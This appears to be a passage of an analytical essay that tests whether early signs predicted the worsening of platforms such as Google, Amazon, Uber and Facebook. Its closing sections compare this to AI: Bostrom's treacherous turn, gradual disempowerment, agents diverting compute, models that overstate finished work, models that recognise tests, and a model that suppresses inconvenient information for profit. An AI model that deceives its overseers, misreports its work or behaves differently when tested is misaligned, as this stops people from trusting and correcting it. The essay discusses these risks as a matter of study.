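Prices below cost are easy to see, and they predict price increases, since losses can't go on forever. But they don't show whether prices will rise more than costs require. Facebook also didn't need this kind of subsidy, as it was already profitable in 2009, five years before it began using people's browsing to target ads.

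A platform's reliance on advertising revenue reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't predict when it will matter. Google had sold ads for more than a decade when it halved the number on its mobile pages, and it still depended on them when it later filled those pages again. That dependence stayed the same for twenty years, so it can't explain why Google changed course when it did.

Lock-in fits the order of events better. The Norwegian Consumer Council argues that big technology companies can make their services worse once they have become dominant and restricted competition. But Unity still had to cancel its installation fee, even though its customers were locked in. PhonePe and Google Pay handle most of India's UPI payments, yet they don't charge for ordinary ones. Outsiders could see that Google was the default search engine on most phones, but not how much it was paying for that.

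Internal tests are no use to outsiders as an early sign, because outsiders usually learn of them years later from a lawsuit. The tests are also ambiguous, because even a company that wants to protect its users has to measure what annoys them.

A change in a company's targets may better predict when a reversal will come. Facebook listed its shares two years before it announced the tracking, and Uber told investors in February 2020 that growth alone was no longer enough, three years before it changed British drivers' pay. But most successful platforms eventually list their shares. Unity did so in 2020 and Instacart in 2023, and both later withdrew changes that had angered customers. New leadership can also improve terms, as when Unity's new chief executive cancelled the fee. Growth doesn't have to slow before a reversal. Amazon's search pages got worse while its sales were still growing quickly.

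The removal of an opt-out looks like the most promising sign. Google took away advertisers' exact-match option three years before it began charging for extra links. Facebook abolished its user votes, another form of control, 18 months before it announced the tracking. Users notice such losses. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of online complaints about low-quality AI content, found people objecting to autoplay that switched itself back on and to dislike buttons that no longer worked. However, the study didn't compare platforms that removed controls with platforms that kept them. Removing an option also makes terms worse in itself, so it may be the start of a reversal rather than an early sign of one.

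The loss of information came too late to be an early sign. Google cut its search reports in 2020, after it had changed the auction, and Uber removed fares from drivers' reports after it changed their pay. People could still treat such a loss as a sign that more changes are coming.

The entries marked "none found" are also weak evidence, because there are only six comparison cases and they aren't a random sample. Even if 39 percent of all platforms that never reverse had removed an opt-out, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of six chosen at random had done so. If half of all platforms that reverse had also removed one, seeing this sign would raise an even chance of reversal only to 56 percent, far below the 91 percent in the first example.

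### Forecasts about Uber

Forecasts made at the time are fairer evidence, because the forecasters didn't know what would happen. In August 2017 Brent Goldfarb, who taught management at the University of Maryland, told Reuters that a "reckoning" was coming and that Uber would have to raise its prices, though he gave no date or amount. He was right, but the forecast was easy because Uber had lost $708 million in a single quarter that year and Kalanick had said that the low fares were temporary.

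He also warned that demand would fall, perhaps substantially, when prices rose. Higher fares probably put some people off, but Uber's total trips, including deliveries, rose from 6.9 billion in 2019 to 9.4 billion in 2023.

Goldfarb saw that Uber needed to raise prices, but Bruce Schaller, a consultant and former New York City transport official, made a more informative forecast in the same article. He said that Uber had room to raise prices and could be profitable, and he had evidence for this. When New York taxis raised fares by 20 percent, they lost only 4 to 5 percent of their customers, so their revenue rose by about 14 or 15 percent. Uber's own data showed a steeper drop in demand but also suggested that higher prices would increase revenue. When its app warned passengers that the fare had doubled, purchases fell at once by about 40 percent, but sixty rides at double the price still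 bring in 20 percent more than a hundred at the old one.

Hubert Horan, the consultant who estimated Uber's subsidy, made the boldest forecast. In December 2017 he argued that Uber could never make lasting profits unless it could exploit "significant anti-competitive market power". Two years later he wrote that Uber showed no sign that it could ever make sustainable profits. He argued that it had never achieved the dominance it needed, because taxi services lack strong economies of scale.

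Anyone who scored Horan's 2019 forecast in 2021 would have marked it correct, but it turned out to be wrong. In November 2021 the editor of the website that ran his series introduced him by noting that Mother Jones had devoted a full article to his work on Uber's "irredeemable business model". Uber then made its first full-year operating profit, $1.1 billion in 2023, after a loss of $1.8 billion the year before, according to City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. It made $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

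The 2017 forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional. In August 2023, when Uber was close to breaking even, Horan calculated that its net profit margin had improved by about 11 percentage points in a year. He attributed 6 or 7 of those points to Uber keeping more of each fare, which he linked to its pricing algorithms and to cuts in service outside the busiest areas. By then he was describing Uber's dominance as secure. If it was, his condition applied and the forecast stands. But if profits alone count as proof of market power, the forecast could never have failed, and the other evidence of that power is mixed.

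Horan also thought in 2023 that Uber had used up most of the gains from these changes. Uber's operating profit rose from 0.8 percent of what customers paid that year to 2.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

He was better at predicting where the profit would come from. In 2017 he calculated from leaked accounts that drivers' share of passengers' payments had dropped from 83 percent in 2014 to 68 percent in 2016. More drivers quit, and Uber raised their share to 80 percent in 2017. The exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that Uber had already tried to take much more from drivers and backed down when they left. This episode was a better early sign of how drivers would fare than Uber's losses were.

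Uber itself gave the plainest warning when it wrote in its 2019 prospectus that it expected drivers to become more dissatisfied. But according to Horan, the prospectus left out what drivers earned, how many quit and what passengers paid for rides alone, so outsiders couldn't estimate how far pay might fall.

The Economist was more cautious than Horan, writing in April 2019 that history suggested profits would be "hard to come by". That was true of Uber's next four years, but such a vague forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

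### Did the decayed platforms die?

In January 2023 Doctorow wrote that Facebook and Twitter were "circling the drain". He argued that the companies had taken so much from their users that most were "only a hair's breadth away from quitting", so a small further annoyance would make some leave. Each departure would make the network less useful to everyone else, and more would follow.

Suppose ten friends use a network. Each month, each gets $1 of value from every other friend on it and suffers $8 of annoyance. Each therefore gets $9 of value and is $1 better off staying. If two leave, the other eight each get only $7 of value, so they do better to leave too. If the annoyance were only $4, those eight would still be $3 better off staying. Doctorow's forecast therefore depended on how far the value users got from staying exceeded the annoyance.

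Facebook's users don't seem to have been very close to leaving. In an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user valued access to Facebook at about $32 a month. That value depends on friends staying, so it could still disappear if many people left at once, but a slightly more annoying feed probably wouldn't cause a mass departure.

In June 2026 an average of 3.6 billion people a day used at least one app owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company, 3 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Meta reports higher Q2 revenue, lower net income* (Xinhua, 2026). Meta showed 14 percent more ads than a year before, which works out to about 11 percent more per user, and charged 12 percent more for each ad. Instagram alone had reached 2 billion daily users, according to *Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines due to legal expenses* (Ortutay, 2026).

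Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, up 26 percent. Its operating profit fell by 37 percent, but only because costs rose by 68 percent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, attributed the higher costs to capital spending. The best evidence for Doctorow is that Meta recently reported its first ever fall in users, by 20 million, according to 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real*. That is less than 1 percent of the total, but Meta's figures combine several apps, so they could hide a larger decline at Facebook itself.

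Doctorow's forecast, "then they die", has been wrong about Facebook for almost four years. Twitter is a poorer test because a new owner changed it so abruptly. The forecast had a basis, since Friendster, MySpace and Bebo all collapsed, but MySpace's users could leave more easily than Facebook's could later.

Doctorow also defended his forecast in a way that made it hard to disprove. In Marketplace's *A theory of how internet platforms die* (2023), the interviewer objected that people were still using the supposedly dying platforms. Doctorow answered that some users were moving to smaller networks and that those who stayed might be locked in. Both points may be true, but they make users count as evidence for his theory whether they leave or stay. A testable forecast would include a date and a number, such as a platform losing half its users within five years.

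In his later book, Doctorow says that these companies survive in a worse state instead of dying. A reviewer in the Australian magazine Overland compared them to zombies. This version fits Facebook better, but Doctorow wrote it after seeing that Facebook had survived, so Facebook can't be used to test it.

### Hindsight and missing cases

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1998 Brin and Page warned mainly that ads would corrupt the ranking of results, but the best evidence is of an increase in the number of ads, so their warning was less prophetic than it now looks. In his letter for 2005, Bezos admitted that Amazon's data favoured higher prices. This now looks like a hint of what was coming, but a reader at the time could just as easily have taken it as a reason to trust Amazon.

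Hindsight also affects how people date the reversals. Businesses and publishers lost unpaid reach on Facebook in several steps, including in 2014 and 2018, and The American Prospect's *Brown Stage Capitalism* (2025) adds that Facebook began burying posts with outside links in 2017. People can therefore choose the date that fits their explanation, such as 2014 if they blame the stock listing or 2018 if they blame competition from TikTok.

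An executive's alarm could be a rare and valuable sign of a coming reversal or an almost worthless one. The known examples may suffer from selection bias, which arises when cases come to attention for reasons related to their outcome. Gomes's emails about money and search are public because the government sued Google. Managers at many other companies may have written similar emails without a reversal following, but nobody sued those companies, so outsiders haven't read the emails.

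Companies that never reverse also attract less study, because steady good service rarely makes news. One reader of Krugman's essay suggested Wegmans as an example, an American supermarket chain that, in the reader's view, treats its staff and customers well and continues to thrive. Wegmans isn't an online platform, but the same problem applies to platforms. Platforms that went bankrupt while still treating users well are also missing from the evidence, though they might have reversed if they had survived.

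With so few cases, it is easy to find a new sign that seems to fit. One example is a company backing down and then trying again. Facebook backed down over privacy, Uber over drivers' pay and Unity over its fees, and each later tried something similar. These cases suggested the sign, so they can't also confirm it. Wikipedia is a counterexample, since its founders raised the idea of ads in 2002 and it still has none.

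### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the early signs would start with platforms chosen without regard to what later happened to them, such as every shopping, transport and social app that had a million users at the end of 2012. Researchers who didn't know which platforms later reversed would date each sign from records of the time, such as archived web pages and company filings. Other researchers would then check each platform's terms over the next ten years, using a definition of reversal fixed in advance.

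If a sign appeared in 90 percent of reversals and 60 percent of other cases, researchers would need about 30 platforms that reversed and 30 that did not to detect the difference reliably, so five well-documented reversals are far too few.

Whether platforms seemed to be getting worse could depend on what was measured. In an article for a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in social media, the design professor Ruby Thelot argued that platforms aren't getting worse. He cited a 2026 customer survey in which satisfaction with social media rose by 1 percent, to 75 out of 100. 404 Media replied that the survey asked about things like loading speed and ease of navigation, and cited polls in which most voters said that social media harms society.

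Neither measure shows whether a platform's terms got worse. An app can load faster while it collects more data, and people can think an app is bad for society even if its terms never changed. Thelot also suggested that some older users are disappointed because their own lives have changed. Researchers could test this by following the same people over time, or by comparing new users with earlier users of the same age.

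Doctorow claims that the first result in an Amazon search costs on average 29 percent more than the best match. NPR's Planet Money's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) reports that Amazon says his whole theory about it is wrong, and that the value it offers customers has "only gotten better and better". Amazon also objects to counting advertising and delivery in sellers' fees, because sellers can choose not to buy them. Researchers would have to decide before looking at the data whether a charge counts as optional when sellers who refuse it lose most of their sales.

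The closest existing study is *Postmortem Analysis of Decayed Online Social Communities* (2018), which compares Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites that became inactive with ones that stayed alive. Histories of reversals lack such a comparison group. The study looks for cascades of inactivity, in which people stop taking part one after another, and finds that no single measure of a site's network drives them. But it measures how active members were, not how well the company treated them. A platform can treat its users badly and still keep them active, as Facebook's survival shows, so we can't learn from the study which signs come before a reversal.

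## What the cases show about cooperation that is only a means

A reversal has at least three possible explanations. The company may always have treated users well only as a means to growth. It may have changed because of new leaders, new investors or a shift in culture. Or its costs may have risen because capital became more expensive, a regulator imposed new duties or a subsidy ran out. In all three cases users see good terms followed by worse ones, so they can't tell from the terms alone which explanation is right.

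### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence is what managers wrote in the early years. If they treated users well only for the sake of growth, their plans should show them justifying the good terms by the growth they expected, and might even include a date or condition for ending them. If the company changed later, the early files should show managers turning down money they could safely have made at users' expense. If costs changed, the forecasts should show that managers expected the old terms to continue to cover their costs.

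It is easier to check who was in charge. If the same people ran the company before and after the reversal, a change of leadership can't explain it, though the leaders' own aims may have changed.

Comparing how a company treats different users at the same time can rule out more explanations. Suppose a marketplace raises its commission by 8 percentage points for sellers who have nowhere else to go, and by 2 points for sellers whom a rival is trying to recruit. Both groups deal with the same managers and cost the same to serve, so neither new leaders nor higher costs can explain the 6-point gap. But the gap shows only what motivates the company at the time. A company that once cared about its sellers and then stopped would produce the same gap, so only a comparison from the early years can reveal the early motive.

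### The evidence in the five cases

Some of this evidence is missing for every reversal.

| Case | Early reasons on record | Same chief executive before and after? | Better terms for people who could leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Founders warned in 1998 that ads would bias results | No, Sundar Pichai replaced Larry Page in 2015 | No comparison found |
| Google's ad auction | None found | No, for the same reason | Less price pressure in Japan, perhaps only because bids were lower |
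| Amazon | Bezos said low prices would pay off in the long run | Yes, Bezos until 2021 | No comparison found |
| Uber's drivers | Prospectus forecast lower bonuses | No, Kalanick left in 2017 | Drivers' share rose in 2017 after more of them quit |
| Facebook | None found for its privacy promises | Yes, Zuckerberg throughout | Meta shows fewer ads to people likely to cut their use |

Of the possible explanations, changes in the companies' costs explain the least. US interest rates were close to zero in 2014, when Facebook announced its tracking and Amazon expanded its ads, and still below 3 percent when Google changed its auction in 2017 and 2019. More expensive capital fits only the case of Uber, which extended its pay algorithm across the United States and Britain in 2022 and 2023, as rates were rising. The end of a subsidy explains part of the rise in Uber's fares, and delivery costs explain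 part of Amazon's fees. But neither explains Facebook's tracking or, if the FTC is right, Amazon's Nessie pricing algorithm, because the earlier terms were already profitable.

Costs may explain more at smaller companies. The software executive who blogs as apenwarr (2025) gives two examples in *The evasive evitability of enshittification*. Dropbox promised some free storage forever but hadn't allowed for abandoned accounts, which piled up until the company had to start deleting them. Docker, which hosts software packages, couldn't afford to keep offering unlimited free downloads. In apenwarr's view, most founders who break such promises never planned a bait-and-switch and hadn't worked out the costs. If so, a broken promise is weak evidence that the company made it only to lure users in.

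The same essay argues that companies make their products worse out of fear, not because they have succeeded. It says the two dangerous moments are when the founders lose control and when a product has reached nearly everyone who will ever use it. The author runs Tailscale, a networking company that had just raised money, and was assuring customers that the company wouldn't make its product worse. Google during the code yellow fits this account well, and Raghavan's 2018 warning suggests that the company's culture had changed too. But Google had already removed advertisers' exact-match option in 2014, under Page, one of its founders.

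Amazon and Facebook fit less well. Their founders were still in charge, and Bezos himself ordered Amazon to expand advertising while its sales were growing fast. Zuckerberg kept a majority of the votes after Facebook listed its shares, so new shareholders couldn't have forced him to track people.

Doctorow (2025), in *Enshittification isn't caused by venture capital*, blames weaker restraints on companies, not greedier investors. Besides competition and regulation, he counts a company's own staff as a restraint. While engineers were scarce, those who cared about users could threaten to leave. The industry then laid off about 260,000 people in 2023 and more than 150,000 in 2024. The layoffs came too late to explain reversals between 2014 and 2019. But Raghavan worried about losing engineers in 2018, so the threat was probably real. Even when many employees sincerely want to help users, then,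 the company may treat users well only because it has to keep those employees.

Amazon and Uber provide the best early evidence that good terms were a means to growth, though even this evidence is imperfect. Bezos was writing to shareholders, who expect an argument based on profit whatever his other motives were. Uber's prospectus called its drivers "valued partners", but Fortune reported that cutting their bonuses was one of the few plans it gave for reducing its losses. Uber's retreat over drivers' pay in 2017 also suggests that its generosity already depended on drivers' ability to leave.

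Facebook's treatment of outside developers may be another early example. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Joins Multistate Lawsuit Seeking to End Facebook's Illegal Monopoly* (2020), a coalition of states alleged an "open first–closed later" strategy, with Facebook welcoming other companies' apps and later shutting out those that threatened to compete. Facebook (2021) replied that the states could not show higher prices or a decline in any objective measure of quality. That reply concerned users and didn't address Facebook's treatment of developers. A judge dismissed the states' case in 2021, mainly because they had waited too long to sue.

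Meta sets ad load separately for each person, which gives the clearest comparison of users at the same moment and is good evidence that its restraint about ads is now instrumental. This doesn't show why Facebook promised privacy in 2004, and nobody has published documents that do.

### The owners changed, not the algorithm

In each of these cases, people at the company, not the ranking or pricing algorithm, decided to change the terms. People at Google chose to raise the runner-up's click rate, and the auction software calculated prices from the number they gave it. Amazon's staff switched Nessie on and off. Uber replaced its formula for drivers' pay. If the staff had restored the old settings, the old terms would have come back at once, because the software had no goal of its own. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about companies. The algorithms let those companies change terms for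 millions of people quickly and without being noticed.

An algorithm can also make a service worse while its settings stay the same. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that social media feeds learn to predict clicks and viewing, which reflect quick reactions more than considered judgement. The feed then affects what people click on next, and the algorithm learns from those clicks too. Facebook's 2018 decision to reward conversation could have favoured quarrels in this way without anyone at the company intending it.

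The company and the algorithm are harder to separate when the algorithm is a language model. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes models that were given ordinary business instructions, such as "prioritize shareholder value", and developed systematic ways of suppressing inconvenient information. Nessie's designers specified when it should raise a price, whereas a manager who gives a model this kind of instruction specifies no method, so the model has to find one. The company still sets the goal and could delete the instruction, but it may not know what the model is doing to achieve that goal.

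### Companies as slow AIs

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a speech from December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argued that they are artificial, that the law treats them as persons, and that they pursue goals while replacing their employees much as a body replaces its cells.

Stross started from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything within reach into them. Companies have many different aims, but they all need revenue, which he compared to a mammal's need to breathe. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. On this view, a search company can sincerely want to help people find things and still fill its pages with ads when revenue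 runs short.

Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, also sees companies as slow AIs, according to Boing Boing (2017). Its report on the speech adds that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether runaway AI is possible.

Stross thought companies could be controlled. Cars have seat belts and crumple zones because regulators required them. But he warned that industries can capture their regulators, and that the law can be too slow. Uber had already spread around the world by the time Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service, eight years after the company was founded.

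### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of an AI whose cooperation is only a means comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The passage is available as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines researchers testing an AI in a sealed environment. The AI behaves better as it gets more intelligent, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

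The planned version resembles Sobel's model, in which an enemy acts like a friend until the stakes are high enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a weak agent trades with others because it can't take what it wants, and stops trading when it can. Lock-in gives a platform a milder form of the power to take what it wants.

Bostrom also describes a version that involves no plan. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering questions well, being pleasant and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. Its goal stayed the same throughout, and it had nothing to hide before it worked this out.

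The platforms' behavior fits a constant goal pursued by changing means better than it fits a planned betrayal. Google needed revenue in both 2004 and 2019. In 2004 it could grow by giving people useful results and few ads. It later learned from experiments that it could earn more by raising advertisers' prices. There is no evidence that anyone in 2004 was planning this, but an investigator who found no such plan in the company's files that year would have been wrong to conclude that advertisers were safe.

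### What happens when dependence ends

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Pay for human labour makes up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI betraying anyone, and making each system obey its designers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

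The platform cases support part of this argument. Uber treated drivers better when too many were quitting. But Facebook still needs billions of people to use its apps, so the cases show what happens when dependence weakens, a much less drastic change than its ending.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that compete to reproduce. While people control the process, they can favour aligned systems, meaning those that serve human interests. Once the AI population no longer depends on people, alignment lasts only if it still brings some advantage. As a simplified example, suppose 99 percent of systems are aligned, but aligned ones make 5 percent fewer copies in each generation. After 50 generations about 88 percent are aligned, and after 100 only 37 percent, although no individual system has changed its goals. A company's culture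 could shift in a similar way if managers who meet revenue targets are promoted more often than those who object.

The model's remedy is for people to keep offering benefits specifically to aligned systems. This assumes that aligned systems would otherwise be at a disadvantage, which may not be true.

Markets might also restrain AI systems. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that can divert a company's computing power to their own tasks. The more they divert, the more valuable useful work becomes, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that affects everyone, which reduces the return to useful work more than it reduces the reward for diverting. The economy can therefore settle at a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and these implied a low level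 for now. This is weak evidence, since nobody has measured these quantities and the numbers are AI models' guesses about systems like themselves.

### What carries over to AI

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects the argument that AI must be safe because companies have been tolerable. Companies consist of people, who don't all want the same things. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution, and even a tobacco company's staff would object to being turned into paperclips. Companies also face governments and rivals at least as powerful as they are, while an AI far more intelligent than people might face nothing as powerful as itself.

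Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, adds in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that companies can do a lot of work at once but can't react faster than the people in them. Governments can control companies partly because of this slowness. Even so, the US government didn't sue Google until 2020, three years after the charge for extra links, and the verdict came in 2024. An AI that acted much faster could do its harm before a government had time to sue.

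These objections concern how much damage an AI could do after it stopped cooperating. They don't weaken the main lesson of the platforms, which is that how a platform treats users while it depends on them is weak evidence of how it will treat them once it doesn't. The same is true of an AI, but this doesn't show whether a given AI cares about people or merely needs them.

AI models may also conceal their failings, as the platforms did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Users probably find those tasks the hardest to check. Google's price rises went unnoticed because they were similarly hard to check, but Google hid them deliberately, whereas a model may simply have learned that work that looks good earns approval.

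Other features of the cases don't carry over to AI. A company's main goal is known because it tells its investors that it wants to make money, but an AI has no financial reports that would reveal its goals. Courts could order Google to hand over emails in which managers explained their reasons to one another. Researchers can read what an AI writes while it reasons, but that text may not reveal why it acts as it does.

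*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes giving AI agents a corporate form so that courts could monitor and seize what they own and dissolve any that misbehave. One objection is that this would help a deceptive AI gather resources for a treacherous turn. The paper argues that such an AI would gather them anyway, in less visible ways. The proposal would extend some of the legal checks on companies to AI, but those checks would work only while courts could enforce their orders.

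The third difference is more hopeful. Developers can change an AI's goals before it has any power, whereas nobody could retrain Amazon to care about its sellers. They can also run comparisons that a platform's users never could, such as giving identical copies of a model the same task but making it appear to only some of them that they could get away with cheating. These comparisons work only if the model can't recognise them as tests, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.
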